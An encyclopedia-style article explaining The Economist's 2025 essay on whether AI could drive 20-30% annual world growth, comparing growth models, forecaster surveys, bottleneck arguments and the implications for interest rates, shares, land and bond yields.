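# The Economist's 2025 essay "What if AI made the world's economic growth explode?"

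## The Economist's essay and the growth forecasts it weighs

*What if AI made the world's economic growth explode?* (2025) is a briefing in the British weekly The Economist about what would follow if artificial intelligence (AI) raised world economic growth to 20-30% a year. It went online on 24 July 2025 and ran in the 26 July print edition under the heading "Eureka all day long". One copy of the text is wrongly dated 26 November 2025. The issue had a special focus, "The Economics of Superintelligence", which ran to three articles according to the technology blogger Irving Wladawsky-Berger. In its newsletter on the issue, The Economist called the essay the "more upbeat" of two briefings; the other dealt with the dangers of AI.

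The Economist prints its articles without bylines, but the Society of Professional Economists, a British association, names Henry Curr as the essay's author. The society's list of *Rybczynski Prize essays* describes Curr as economics editor of The Economist in an entry for 2020/21. *2025 Rybczynski Prize Shortlist Announced* (2025) lists the AI essay among five shortlisted for the prize, which honours the year's best writing in business economics.

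### The argument

Curr relies on other people's models, and his argument is a chain of conditions. If companies build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which Curr takes to mean AI that can outperform most people at most desk jobs, firms can automate far more of their output than they do now. If machines replace people well enough, an economy can grow by adding machines without waiting for more workers, though its growth then settles at a constant rate that depends on how much output it saves and reinvests. If AI also takes over research, so that technology improves faster and faster, growth can exceed 20% a year. If machines can do everything, the cost of running them caps wages, and income flows to the owners of capital. If some work still needs people, their pay can rise, and so can the price of what they make. If savers and investors expect all this, they save less and want to invest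 more, which raises real interest rates and has unclear effects on share prices and indebted governments. In July 2025, markets showed little sign of expecting any of it, and Curr closes by contrasting this with a decade in which AI kept beating forecasts of its progress.

Capital is everything durable that people build to produce other things, such as factories, power stations, software and data centres. The labour share is the part of national income that workers receive as pay, and most of the rest goes to owners of capital. The real interest rate is the interest rate minus expected inflation, so a loan at 5% earns the lender about 2% in purchasing power if prices rise by 3%.

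The elasticity of substitution measures how easily one input can replace another. Suppose machines become 10% cheaper relative to wages. With an elasticity of 2, firms respond by using about 20% more machines per worker, and the share of spending that goes to machines rises. With an elasticity of 0.5, they use only about 5% more, and the machines' share falls. At an elasticity of 1 the share stays the same, and much of the argument about wages is over whether the elasticity between AI and workers will be above or below 1.

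### What 20-30% a year means

Curr compares the Silicon Valley figure with the long-run growth of world output. Growth averaged 0.1% a year over the seventeen centuries before 1700, then 0.5% between 1700 and 1820. It reached 1.9% by the end of the 19th century and averaged 2.8% in the 20th. At a steady growth rate *g*, output doubles every ln 2 / ln(1 + *g*) years, which gives the doubling times below.

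| Growth per year | Years to double | Size after ten years (start = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% (before 1700) | 693 | 1.01 |
| 0.5% (1700-1820) | 139 | 1.05 |
| 1.9% (end of the 19th century) | 37 | 1.21 |
| 2.8% (20th century) | 25 | 1.32 |
| 20% | 3.8 | 6.2 |
| 30% | 2.6 | 13.8 |

(Curr gives the first doubling time as "nearly a millennium", presumably because the 0.1% is rounded. Growth of 0.075% a year would double output in about 920 years.)

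Believers in explosive growth, roughly ten times faster than today's, argue from this history that growth rates have jumped before and that people living before 1700 would have found 2.8% absurd. That is a fair reply to anyone who treats 2-3% as a law of nature, but it seems much weaker as evidence for 20%. The growth rate multiplied by five, then by almost four, then by one and a half, and each step took about a century. Reaching 20% would mean multiplying it by seven, and reaching 30% by almost eleven, in far less time. Curr also explains that growth accelerated in the past because more people had more ideas, which raised output. AGI would have to supply the ideas without a growing population.

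### Acemoglu's estimate

The essay credits the 20-30% figure to "the evangelists of Silicon Valley". Some formal work supports it, including a model from the research group Epoch AI in which growth passes 20% once AI can automate about a third of tasks. Curr puts Daron Acemoglu, an economist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, at the other extreme. Acemoglu expects AI to add at most 1-2% to world GDP over ten years, or only 0.1-0.2 percentage points a year. An economy growing at 2.8% a year is 32% larger after ten years, or 33-34% larger with Acemoglu's addition. At 20% a year, it is more than six times its original size.

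Acemoglu derives his forecast from growth accounting over tasks, in which the productivity gain is roughly the share of the economy's tasks that AI takes over multiplied by the average cost saving on those tasks. Curr reports the share as only about 5%. In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) put Acemoglu's resulting gain in total factor productivity (output from given amounts of labour and capital) at around 0.07 percentage points a year, or about 0.7% over a decade. Together, these figures imply an average cost saving of about 14% on the affected tasks. GDP rises somewhat more than productivity because firms also invest more when capital becomes more useful.

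Curr objects to the 5% figure because it rests in part on research from 2023, when AI was less capable. The objection looks right about capability, and it has grown stronger since. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, a US Federal Reserve staff paper (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026), cites evidence that new models complete longer and longer software tasks and that better algorithms make models about three times more efficient each year.

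But correcting the 5% still leaves growth far below 20%. If the share of tasks were 40% at the same saving, the gain would be 5.6% over the decade, or about half a percentage point a year. Doubling the saving as well would raise that to only about one point a year. The Penn Wharton Budget Model's *The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth* uses a fuller model and reaches a similar result. It estimates that generative AI could substantially affect 40% of current GDP, yet finds GDP only 1.5% higher by 2035. Acemoglu's forecast therefore differs from Silicon Valley's less because of the number of tasks than because his accounting leaves out AI that speeds up the invention of new technology.

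Acemoglu does expect large effects on work. In July 2026 he told Guggenheim, for *AI's Economic Reckoning* (2026), that AI would likely displace 10% of jobs within a decade. That forecast is about employment and does not by itself change the growth estimate.

### Where forecasters disagree

Economists and AI insiders still disagree about growth as they did when the essay appeared. In *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth* (2025), Cunningham tabulated published estimates of the extra annual growth from AI, including 1.5% from Goldman Sachs and 2.8% from the economists Baily, Brynjolfsson and Korinek, both from 2023. An essay about the table in the magazine Asterisk, *Why can't technologists and economists agree on AI?* (2026), says economists' estimates are almost uniformly below 3% a year, while AI insiders' are much higher, in some cases near 30%.

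Debate has done little to resolve the disagreement. The Asterisk essay recounts a 2022 tournament in which the Forecasting Research Institute asked 89 superforecasters (people with a verified record of accurate prediction) and 80 AI experts for the probability that the world economy would grow by more than 15% in some year before 2100. The median superforecaster began at 5% and the median AI expert at 25%. The organisers circulated each side's arguments and offered rewards for predicting the other side's answers. By the end, the superforecasters' median had fallen to 2.5% and the experts' was still 25%. In a follow-up, 22 participants each spent 20 to 80 hours on their opponents' case and did not converge either. According to the essay, the arguments on both sides are weak evidence, so people reasonably stay near the beliefs they started with.

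Karger and colleagues tried to find out what the disagreement is about. Between October 2025 and February 2026, by Wladawsky-Berger's (2026) account, they surveyed 69 economists, 52 AI industry and policy experts, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public. Respondents first forecast the US economy for 2030 and 2050, all things considered. They then gave probabilities for three levels of AI capability in 2030 and forecast the economy again under each:

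- In the slow scenario, AI is a capable assistant that can handle half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person a day.
- In the moderate scenario, it can do almost all such jobs of up to five days, and robotaxis can drive anywhere people can.
- In the rapid scenario, AI surpasses humans at most cognitive and physical tasks, and autonomous researchers compress years of work into months or days.

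A capability counted only if AI could deliver it as cheaply and reliably as a human. The scenarios described what AI could do, and respondents were told to account separately for regulation and slow adoption.

The median respondent in every group, including employees of AI companies, expected GDP to grow by 2.5% a year. This is above the usual official and private baselines of 2.0% for the medium run and 1.7% for the long run, but far from explosive. The 20-30% figure came from the AI industry, but it does not seem to be the typical view even there.

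Economists forecast 2.5% growth even though, on average, they gave a 61% chance to moderate or rapid AI progress by 2030 (47% for moderate and 14% for rapid), according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*. Assuming the rapid scenario, economists forecast growth of 3.5% by 2050, and experts as a whole about 4%. That scenario requires at least as much of AI as the essay's definition of AGI, since it includes physical work as well as desk work. So the typical economist can accept Curr's first "if" and still expect growth that the United States has seen before, in the decades after the second world war. Economists' reasons include adoption lags, unfavourable demographics, infrastructure bottlenecks and the slow spread of earlier general-purpose technologies.

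Other effects in the rapid scenario are larger. Economists expect the share of adults in the labour force to fall from 62% to 55% by 2050, with AI causing about half of the drop, or some 10 million lost jobs. They also expect the richest tenth of households to hold 80% of wealth. In response, 72% of them support retraining workers, 37% a universal basic income and 14% a job guarantee.

Cunningham had argued that people disagree about AI and growth mainly because they disagree about how fast AI will improve. Karger and colleagues checked this by splitting the variance of expert forecasts into a part that comes from expecting different scenarios and a part that remains within each scenario. The first part is only 5.2% of the total, according to Marginal Revolution's *Economists on AI and economic growth and employment* (2026), so nearly all of the disagreement is about what very capable AI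 would do to an economy.

This is probably the survey's most useful result, though the design may overstate it. The scenarios fix AI's abilities in 2030, while the long-run forecasts are for 2050. Two people who agree about AI in 2030 may expect very different AI in 2045, and the method counts that difference as a disagreement about economics. The medians also don't show the spread of economists' forecasts, which is much wider under the rapid scenario than in the all-things-considered case.

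Jones, Sacher and colleagues (2026), at the AI company Anthropic, modelled three scenarios for 2026 to 2030, and the results vary widely with the assumptions. In the modest scenario, AI adds less than half a percentage point to GDP growth by 2030. In the extreme one, AI performs almost half of today's cognitive work by then and growth reaches 15% a year. That is four times what Karger's economists expect from rapid progress, but below Silicon Valley's 20%. The scenarios are illustrations, and the abstract gives no probabilities for them.

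### The American economy in late 2026

US growth in the third quarter of 2026 was strong by ordinary standards. Real GDP rose at an annual rate of 4.3%, up from 2.2% in the second quarter, according to the Bureau of Economic Analysis's *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026). The first estimate for the third quarter was 3.4%. In *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter*, Brown (2026) attributes the upward revision to consumer spending and to business investment in software and the AI buildout.

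An annual rate is how much the economy would grow in a year if the quarter's growth continued, so the economy grew by about 1.1% over those three months. At 20% a year, it would grow by 4.7% every quarter. Single quarters are also noisy, and Brown's chart shows growth of 0.2% in the last quarter of 2025.

Productivity, or output per hour worked, is closer to the essay's subject and just as volatile. Quartz (2026) reported that it rose at an annual rate of 0.3% in the first quarter of 2026, and Newsroom America's *US Productivity Rises 3.6% in Third Quarter of 2026* (2026) put the third-quarter rate at 3.6%. The year-on-year figure is steadier, at 2.1% according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*. Carollo and colleagues, who did most of their analysis in June 2026, judge that AI has had only a small effect on aggregate productivity so far and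 that the pickup in recent years probably has causes that predate generative AI. They also find that most firms use AI lightly or not at all.

AI's clearest effect on GDP so far comes from spending. Furman (2026), in *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, puts investment in data centres and their equipment at about 2.5% of GDP, or $840bn a year. Furman ran the part above the 2015-2022 trend, which had reached 1.3% of GDP, through the Federal Reserve's large model of the US economy and found that the buildout had made GDP only about 0.3% higher than it would otherwise have been. The effect is small mainly because, on Furman's assumptions, imports make up about three quarters of the extra investment, and buying a foreign chip adds nothing to American output. Adding the stock-market boom, which makes households richer and more willing to spend, brings the total to about 0.6%.

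Both figures are changes in the level of GDP over a couple of years, not additions to annual growth. They also cover only demand. Furman leaves out any productivity gains from using AI, and calls the signs of such gains "debatable and not large". He warns that this is one model and "not the definitive truth". If data-centre investment stays at the share of GDP it is due to reach at the end of 2026, the buildout's effect in the model levels off at about 0.45% of GDP by the end of 2028.

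## How AI could make growth explode, and what could hold it back

In the essay, Curr relies on automated research for truly explosive growth, but automated production alone can make growth very fast.

### Fully automated production

Investment normally runs into diminishing returns, since a second excavator adds little if there is only one driver. If machines can also do the driver's work, each new machine adds as much as the last. Trammell and Korinek (2023), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, the review of growth models behind this part of the essay, describe the result with a short equation:

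growth rate = saving rate × output per unit of capital − depreciation

Suppose people save and reinvest 25% of output, each $100 of capital produces $40 of output a year, and 5% of the capital wears out annually. The economy then grows by 0.25 × 0.4 − 0.05 = 5% a year. If each $100 of capital produces $80 of output instead, the economy grows by 15% a year. In both cases the growth rate stays constant. For growth to reach 20%, each $100 of capital would have to produce $100 of output a year.

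Curr concludes that fully automating production "would not bring a growth explosion". That is correct if an explosion means growth that keeps accelerating, but an economy growing at 15% a year doubles every five years. In their September 2025 revision, Trammell and Korinek instead emphasise that automating production alone would raise growth dramatically, while automating research alone might not. They also point out that technology would probably keep improving. If output per unit of capital keeps rising, even slowly, the growth rate increases each year.

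Land and raw materials limit growth because machines cannot make more of them. Trammell and Korinek note that natural resources earn less than 5% of income. In their preferred model, long-run growth equals the rate of technological progress divided by that share. With a share of 5%, progress of 1% a year would eventually give growth of 20% a year. But with the saving and depreciation rates above, growth would start just under 6% and take nearly 60 years to pass 10%.

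### Research done by AI

Economists often describe technological progress with an ideas equation:

growth rate of technology = *c* × *R*^λ / *A*^β

*A* is the level of technology, *R* is the number of researchers and *c* is a constant. The exponent λ measures how much extra researchers speed up progress, and it is below 1 if they duplicate each other's work. The exponent β measures how much harder it gets to find ideas as technology advances. Trammell and Korinek cite an estimate by Bloom and colleagues that λ/β is about one third. At that value, each time technology doubles, the world needs eight times as many researchers to keep technology growing at the same rate.

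Population growth can't supply researchers on that scale for long, but computers might. Trammell and Korinek calculate that if AI software were as efficient as the brain, the Nvidia chips in use in early 2026 could run about 10 million virtual researchers, roughly the number of human researchers in the world. That capacity has been doubling about every ten months.

When capital does the research, *R* grows with the capital stock, capital grows with output, and output grows with technology. With a fixed population, the equation becomes:

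growth rate of technology = *constant* × *A*^(λ − β)

If λ is smaller than β, progress slows as before. If they are equal, it continues at a constant rate. If λ is larger, every advance speeds up the next one, and the model reaches a singularity. Suppose λ exceeds β by 1 and technology initially grows at 5% a year. It takes ten years to double, then five, then two and a half, so infinitely many doublings fit into 20 years. Growth passes 20% in year 15, when technology is only four times its starting level.

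Curr treats the singularity as proof that the model must eventually be wrong. That seems right, but it does little to support the sceptics' case, because the model could hold for the first 15 years and fail afterwards.

A better objection is that the estimate of one third is far below the required value of one. On that estimate, automating research while people still do the production raises the long-run rate of technological progress only from a third of the population growth rate to half of it. The condition is easier to meet if machines also do more of the production, because better technology then leads to more capital. Trammell and Korinek show that growth accelerates without limit if λ/(1 − α) exceeds β, where α measures how strongly output depends on capital. If λ/β is one third, α would have to exceed two thirds, about twice capital's current share of income. Once machines can fully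 replace people in production, any contribution of capital to research is enough to make growth accelerate without limit.

The ratio also varies widely between fields. Trammell and Korinek report about 5 for semiconductors and more than 1 for AI software, which is the main reason to think an explosion could start in AI research. They warn that these figures may include progress an industry borrowed from others. Research may also require experiments that must be done one after another, or data that only real economic activity generates.

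*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, a January 2026 working paper by Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, models how progress in one research field speeds up others. For example, better chips can run more AI researchers, which then improve both software and chips. Higher output also pays for more research. Growth becomes explosive if these feedback loops together outweigh the diminishing returns to ideas, so no single field has to meet that condition on its own. In a simple simulation based on trends in AI progress, fully automating software research and automating 5% of research in other fields produces a singularity within six years.

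The six years depend on AI having already taken over software research completely, and on how well large numbers of AI researchers substitute for good ones. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) points out that in the standard model, enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the work on OpenAI's first GPT models. If that is wrong, running more copies of a mediocre AI researcher may do little, and progress depends on which research tasks AI can do at all.

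### AI research in 2026

Curr quotes Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, who predicted that AI systems would probably start producing "novel insights" in 2026, and they have. In November, the mathematician Levent Alpöge of Anthropic released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He found it with Anthropic's AI, Claude, according to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026). The proof is written in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and Lean's community certified it as correct the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Alpöge guided the approach but said he was "far outpaced" by Claude near the end, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

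After this, it would be hard to argue that AI cannot have important new ideas. But mathematics is an unusually favourable case for growth models, because a computer can check a proof, whereas a new drug or battery needs physical trials and then factories.

The other forecast, from the research group AI Futures Project, is that almost fully automated AI laboratories will be doing research by the end of 2027. The best evidence so far is *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) by METR, an independent evaluator that had access to Anthropic's internal data. METR estimated that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, and that AI's help with research probably caused most of the speed-up. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. So the feedback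 loop exists and is already strong in AI research. But twice as fast is some way from an almost fully automated laboratory, and the estimate covers progress in AI, not in technology generally.

### Epoch AI's GATE model

Epoch AI's model of the world economy, GATE, combines automated production with research that improves AI. In *GATE* (2025), the technical paper, Epoch AI describes three linked parts:

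- Investment in chips and research increases "effective compute", which is computing power adjusted for better algorithms.
- Compute used for training determines which tasks AI can do, and compute used for running AI determines how many digital workers there are to do them.
- Digital workers, people and other capital produce output, and part of that output goes back into AI.

An imaginary planner chooses how much to save and invest so as to maximise the value of consumption over time. In the basic version, the planner knows in advance how AI will develop.

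The essay's two GATE figures are accurate. *AI and explosive growth redux* (Potlogea and Ho, 2025) reports that growth can exceed 20% once AI can do 30% of tasks, and that the optimal investment in AI for 2025 was $25trn. Curr doesn't mention that growth above 30% requires AI that can do 50-70% of tasks, or that the same default simulation has the world economy growing by 23% in 2027, which Potlogea and Ho themselves consider extremely unlikely.

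The model's 20% growth also depends partly on its $25trn of investment, according to Potlogea and Ho. That sum is about 24% of world output. Curr calls it 50 times larger than the $500bn for OpenAI's Stargate project, but OpenAI planned to spend that money over four years, so the gap in yearly spending is even larger. Because nobody invests on this scale, GATE gives little reason to expect 20% growth in the real economy when AI reaches a third of tasks.

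Economists' main objection, according to Curr, is that companies would not invest that much in research that largely benefits others. Epoch AI added options to account for this, for investors who doubt how far automation can go, and for displaced workers who never move to other tasks. With all three switched on, growth is 12% when AI can do 40% of tasks, and it still becomes explosive around full automation. The first two options together reduce the initial investment only from 24% to about 15% of world output.

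Potlogea and Ho see this as a sign that the result is robust. It could equally mean that the model lacks something important, since its recommended investment is still far more than anyone invests, even with the obvious explanations included by Epoch AI. They admit they do not know the main reason for the gap. Critics have pointed to the slow spread of new technology, the difficulty of robotics and the market power of AI companies. Ben Golub, who reviewed the model for Epoch AI, called its assumptions about adjustment costs controversial but valued having "a starting point to argue about".

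People at AI companies make the opposite complaint, that GATE underestimates how quickly AI could improve itself. In popular accounts of an "intelligence explosion", software gets much better within months without more chips or a larger economy. GATE can produce this only with absurd growth rates of more than 1,000% a year. It also leaves out productivity growth unrelated to AI. Potlogea and Ho conclude from the criticism on both sides that great confidence in either direction is a mistake, which may be so, though such criticism doesn't show that GATE's numbers are right.

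### Bottlenecks

Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones set out the main argument against explosive growth in a 2017 working paper, later published as *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*. They argue that growth may depend less on what an economy does well than on what is essential and hard to improve. This applies the Baumol effect to the whole economy. As some things get cheaper, the rest take up a larger share of spending.

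Curr illustrates this with food. In 1909 Americans bought 3,400 calories of food a day, which cost 43% of their incomes. They now buy 3,900 calories for 11%. Food became much cheaper, but people bought only 15% more of it, so its share of the economy shrank. Further progress in farming therefore adds less to growth than the same progress did a century ago.

A simple model shows how strong the effect can be. Suppose output requires many equally important tasks, with an elasticity of substitution between them of one half, and AI makes some of them free. If the workers doing the other tasks carry on as before, output is multiplied by 1/(1 − *s*), where *s* is the share of tasks that become free, so making half of all tasks free only doubles output. If the workers who did the free tasks move to the remaining ones, the multiple is squared.

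| Share of tasks made free | Output if workers stay put (start = 1) | Output if displaced workers move |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.1 | 1.2 |
| 50% | 2 | 4 |
| 90% | 10 | 100 |
| 99% | 100 | 10,000 |

Free food would have made Americans about 75% richer in 1909 and would make them about 12% richer now, according to the formula for workers who stay in their jobs.

Most of the gain comes from automating the last few tasks, so an economy can automate a great deal before output rises much. But the table does not show how quickly automation happens. Doubling output over ten years means growth of 7% a year, and quadrupling it means 15%. Even with bottlenecks this strong, growth could reach double digits for a while if automation is fast enough. This probably explains how GATE can still produce explosive growth with an elasticity of about 0.6, and why Davidson and colleagues find that their result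 survives bottlenecks when automation is fast.

The economist Tyler Cowen, whom Curr quotes, expects it to be slow. He lists energy, "human stupidity", regulation, data and sluggish institutions among the things that could hold AI back, and he thinks these constraints tighten as AI gets stronger. Aghion and his co-authors add that even a superintelligence might run out of ideas to find. In the ideas equation, β would then keep rising until progress stopped.

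Charles Jones has since tried to estimate when this might happen. *Past Automation and Future A.I* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) estimates how much automation contributed to American growth and projects it forward. Had firms automated no further tasks after 1950, there would have been almost no productivity growth between then and 2023. Yet continued automation, including by AI, makes output only 4% higher by 2040 than it would be without the acceleration in growth, and 19% higher by 2060. Jones and Tonetti simulate one future in which machines eventually do everything and income becomes infinite, and another in which a few tasks always need people and growth finally slows. The two look very similar for the next 75 years. In the slides for *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026), Jones concludes that growth could explode, "but slowly".

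Jones and Tonetti call their numbers very preliminary, and they asked ChatGPT to estimate how much of each industry firms had automated in the past. The larger problem is that a model fitted to older technologies, such as tractors and office computers, will tend to predict automation at the same speed. In the paper's fastest scenario, growth rises to 13% a year by 2040, according to Bayesian Investor's *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026). The blog's author expects at least 30% by then, predicting that automation will come sooner than Jones expects. So the theory of bottlenecks does not itself rule out the essay's growth rates. The forecasts depend mostly on the assumed speed of automation, and history may be a poor guide to that.

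Curr replies that a superintelligence might remove the bottlenecks too, by finding new sources of energy or speeding up robotics. This is a good reply for engineering problems, although someone still has to build the power stations and robots. It is weaker for regulation and institutions, where people have to agree to change. Curr also cites Dominic Coey of Meta, who argues that AGI could transform life even if bottlenecks keep measured GDP down. Smartphones changed a great deal without a visible effect on growth. Coey's argument is a reason to care less about GDP, but it does not support a forecast of 20-30% growth.

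### What double-digit growth would need

Moll and Imas (2026), in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, are economists who believe that an explosion in AI's capabilities is already under way. They still consider growth above 10% extremely unlikely in the next 10-15 years, because in their view it needs five things at once:

- Automation has to be fast and reach the whole economy.
- People have to keep spending heavily on what AI automates, and not shift their spending to things that need human work or scarce materials.
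- There has to be someone to buy the output, and firms have to invest to produce it.
- Cyberattacks using AI must not destroy much economic value.
- AI has to automate research, so that technology improves explosively.

The list usefully corrects models that assume most of these conditions are met. It may be slightly too strict, since fully automating production could give 15% growth with no progress in research, as in the calculation above. But capital would first have to become twice as productive, and the first three conditions would be harder to meet.

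Moll and Imas suggest growth of 4-5% a year as a more reasonable baseline, though they stress that it is not a forecast. They recommend asking how much richer people will be in 15 years before naming a growth rate. Becoming twice as rich in that time would take growth of 4.7% a year, and becoming ten times as rich would take 16.6%. Their baseline is more optimistic than that of the economists surveyed by Karger and colleagues, who forecast 3.5% even if AI progress is rapid.

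Moll and Imas also point to a bet that US real GDP per person will not grow by 15% in any year through 2033. Growth is measured from the previous peak, according to EconoTimes' *AI Economy Roundup Spotlights 15% GDP Per Capita Bet and Growth Outlook* (2026), so a rebound from a recession would not be enough by itself. The economist Arnold Kling read the odds as four to one against such a rise. The bet is a much better test of Silicon Valley's forecast than of the 4-5% baseline, because the sceptics would still win if growth reached 12%.

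## What explosive growth would do to interest rates and asset prices

Anyone who expects explosive growth has an obvious reason to own capital, but Curr points out that it is hard to know which assets to buy, because very fast growth should bring very high real interest rates. Rates would start to rise as soon as people saw the boom coming. Companies would want to borrow far more, first for data centres and power stations and then for the ordinary factories and infrastructure of a larger economy. GATE's optimal investment of $25trn in one year is an extreme example. Households would also want to save less, since people who expect to be much richer soon have little reason to go without now. Interest rates would have to rise until enough people agreed to postpone their spending.

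The investment boom has already begun, on a much smaller scale. Wachter and Wachter (2026), in *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, put capital spending by the five largest American technology firms at $380bn in 2025, with forecasts of about twice that for 2026. Companies increasingly borrow to pay for this spending, according to *AI and the global economy*, a paper from the Bank for International Settlements, which serves central banks.

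### The Ramsey rule

The wish to save less has a standard formula, named after the economist Frank Ramsey:

*r* = ρ + *g*/σ

Here *r* is the real interest rate and *g* is the growth rate of consumption per person. Impatience, ρ, is the rate at which people discount the future only because it comes later. The elasticity of intertemporal substitution, σ, measures how willing people are to let their consumption vary from year to year. When σ is low, people strongly prefer steady spending, so faster growth raises the interest rate by more.

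*Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (Chow, Halperin and Mazlish, 2023) gives an example with σ = 1 and ρ = 1%. Growth of 1% a year then implies a real interest rate of 2%, close to what rich countries had at the time, and growth of 30% implies a rate of 31%. A risk of human extinction would also raise the rate, because people save less for a future they may not see. Each extra 1% of annual risk adds about one percentage point to ρ. Investors therefore could not tell from high real rates whether to expect a boom or a catastrophe, but low rates are evidence against both.

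The rule has some support in the data. Chow and colleagues compared real interest rates with professional growth forecasts from a survey covering 89 countries. When forecasters raised their ten-year growth forecast by one percentage point, real rates rose by between 0.2 and 1 point, and by 0.53 on average. At that average, a jump to 30% growth would raise real rates by about 15 points, half as much as in the example. This is a very long extrapolation. The regressions on consecutive surveys leave out any case where the growth forecast moved by more than half a point, and changes in forecasts explain at most a tenth of the changes in rates.

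The rule can also fail. Growth would not make people save less if they cared only about keeping up with others, or if AI kept inventing new things worth buying. Great uncertainty can make people save as a precaution. For the economy as a whole, that uncertainty would have to be enormous to offset the effect of faster growth. With σ = 1, cancelling out a ten-point rise in expected growth takes a standard deviation of about 45 percentage points in annual growth. But a worker whose job AI might take could easily face that much uncertainty.

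### Shares

A share is worth the present value of its future dividends. Faster growth raises the dividends, and higher interest rates reduce what they are worth today. If dividends grow at the same rate as the economy forever, and if investors ask for no extra return for risk, then:

price / dividend = 1/(*r* − *g*)

The table shows what happens when growth rises from 2% to 4% and ρ is 2%, with *r* taken from the Ramsey rule.

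| σ | Real rate at 2% growth | Price/dividend | Real rate at 4% growth | Price/dividend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 6% | 25 | 10% | 17 |
| 1 | 4% | 50 | 6% | 50 |
| 1.5 | 3.3% | 75 | 4.7% | 150 |

The same good news cuts share prices by a third, leaves them alone or doubles them, depending on whether σ is below, at or above 1. Curr reports that economists disagree about this. Macroeconomists tend to think that rates rise faster than growth, so shares fall, and finance professors tend to think the opposite. (One sentence in the 2023 draft by Chow and colleagues states the condition the wrong way round.)

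The evidence on σ is poor. Chow and colleagues cite an estimate of 0.1, based on how people choose their mortgages, that would imply a crash in share prices. But with σ that low, the Ramsey rule gives a real interest rate of 11% when growth is only 1%, so the estimate can't be right for bond markets, at least in this simple model. Their own average of 0.53 implies a σ of about 1.9, which favours the finance professors. But noisy data tend to push such estimates too high, and Chow and colleagues do not put much weight on the exact number.

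With σ = 1.5, the formula also stops working before growth becomes explosive. Once growth reaches 6%, the real rate equals the growth rate and the share price becomes infinite. The value of shares then depends on how long the boom lasts, which the formula does not include. With σ = 0.5, the formula still works. At 20% growth, the real rate is 42% and shares sell for about 4.5 times their dividends, a multiple 82% lower than at 2% growth.

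All this concerns the average share. Owners of a company that builds AGI might do much better, or the government might nationalise it. *Hedging the Singularity* (Chen, 2026) argues that AI shares could also be expensive because people may buy them as insurance against a singularity that takes away their income. Investors would then pay a high price even if they thought a singularity unlikely. (Chen, an economist at the Federal Reserve Board, wrote only the preface, and AI agents generated the rest.) High prices for AI shares are therefore weak evidence that investors expect explosive growth.

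### Cash and land

Cash in the bank looks safer, since savers would earn the higher interest rates without risking a fall in the value of their assets. But Curr warns that central banks might miss what was happening and keep rates too low, so that inflation eroded the savings. Kevin Warsh, who now chairs the Federal Reserve, expects AI to be "structurally disinflationary", according to The Breakdown's *AI could send interest rates higher*. The newsletter describes him voting to leave interest rates unchanged although inflation was far above the 2% target. If Warsh is wrong about AI's effect on prices, people holding cash will lose purchasing power.

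The argument for owning land is that its supply is fixed and a superintelligence might want a great deal of it for solar panels and data centres. Chow and colleagues agree that its value could soar, but only if AI can replace workers and cannot find substitutes for land. High interest rates would push land prices down. A plot that earns a constant rent of $1,000 a year is worth $25,000 when the real rate is 4% and about $3,300 when it is 30%, so rents would have to rise a lot just to keep land prices from falling. Buyers would also struggle to borrow, because at 30% the first year's interest on a $300,000 mortgage is about $90,000.

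### What bond yields reveal about expectations

Government bonds are a better guide to expectations than shares or land because their payments are fixed. An investor who expected real rates of 10% would sell long-term bonds now. A ten-year inflation-linked bond that pays everything at maturity loses more than half its value if its yield rises from 2% to 10%. Enough selling would raise yields years before any boom, even if most households had never thought about AGI.

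In *AGI and the EMH*, a 2023 post, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish observed that 30- to 50-year real interest rates were low. They concluded that either transformative AI was a long way off or markets were badly underestimating it. Halperin told Curr in 2025 that markets were "not forecasting it with high probability". In March 2026, on the Mercatus Center podcast episode *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI*, he was still discussing why interest rates did not reflect Silicon Valley's growth expectations.

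The words "high probability" matter here. Suppose, as in the example above, that σ is 1 and ρ is 1%, and that growth over the next ten years will be either 1% or 30%. The ten-year real yield then depends on the chance of explosive growth as follows.

| Chance of 30% growth | Ten-year real yield |
|---|---|
| 0% | 2.0% |
| 10% | 3.0% |
| 25% | 4.7% |
| 50% | 8.5% |
| 100% | 31% |

A small chance of explosive growth has little effect on yields because a bond is most valuable to its owner if growth stays slow, so its price mainly reflects that outcome. A 10% chance of a boom starting only in year six would raise the yield by less than 0.8 percentage points. Under the Ramsey rule, ordinary yields are therefore strong evidence that investors don't consider explosive growth likely, but they can't show that investors dismiss it. Curr's statement that markets are "very far from pricing in explosive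 growth" seems right if it means that investors don't forecast 20-30% growth, but too strong if it means that they don't see even a 10% chance of it.

Company spending suggests higher expectations for growth. Wachter and Wachter argue that the big technology firms risk bankruptcy unless their profits grow in line with their investment. In their model, spending on this scale implies the firms expect high GDP growth, though with great uncertainty. Firms building data centres may simply be more optimistic than bond investors.

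### How bonds react to new AI models

Curr also cites *Pricing Transformative AI* (2025), in which Andrews and Farboodi looked at US government bonds around 15 AI release events in 2023 and 2024. Yields fell by an average of more than 12 basis points (0.12 percentage points), and the fall lasted at least 15 trading days. Curr reads this as a sign that markets doubt Silicon Valley, since the Ramsey rule predicts a rise. Andrews and Farboodi agreed that the releases might have made investors more pessimistic about growth, but they also concluded that investors take transformative AI seriously, because AI news moved the price of bonds that have nothing to do with AI.

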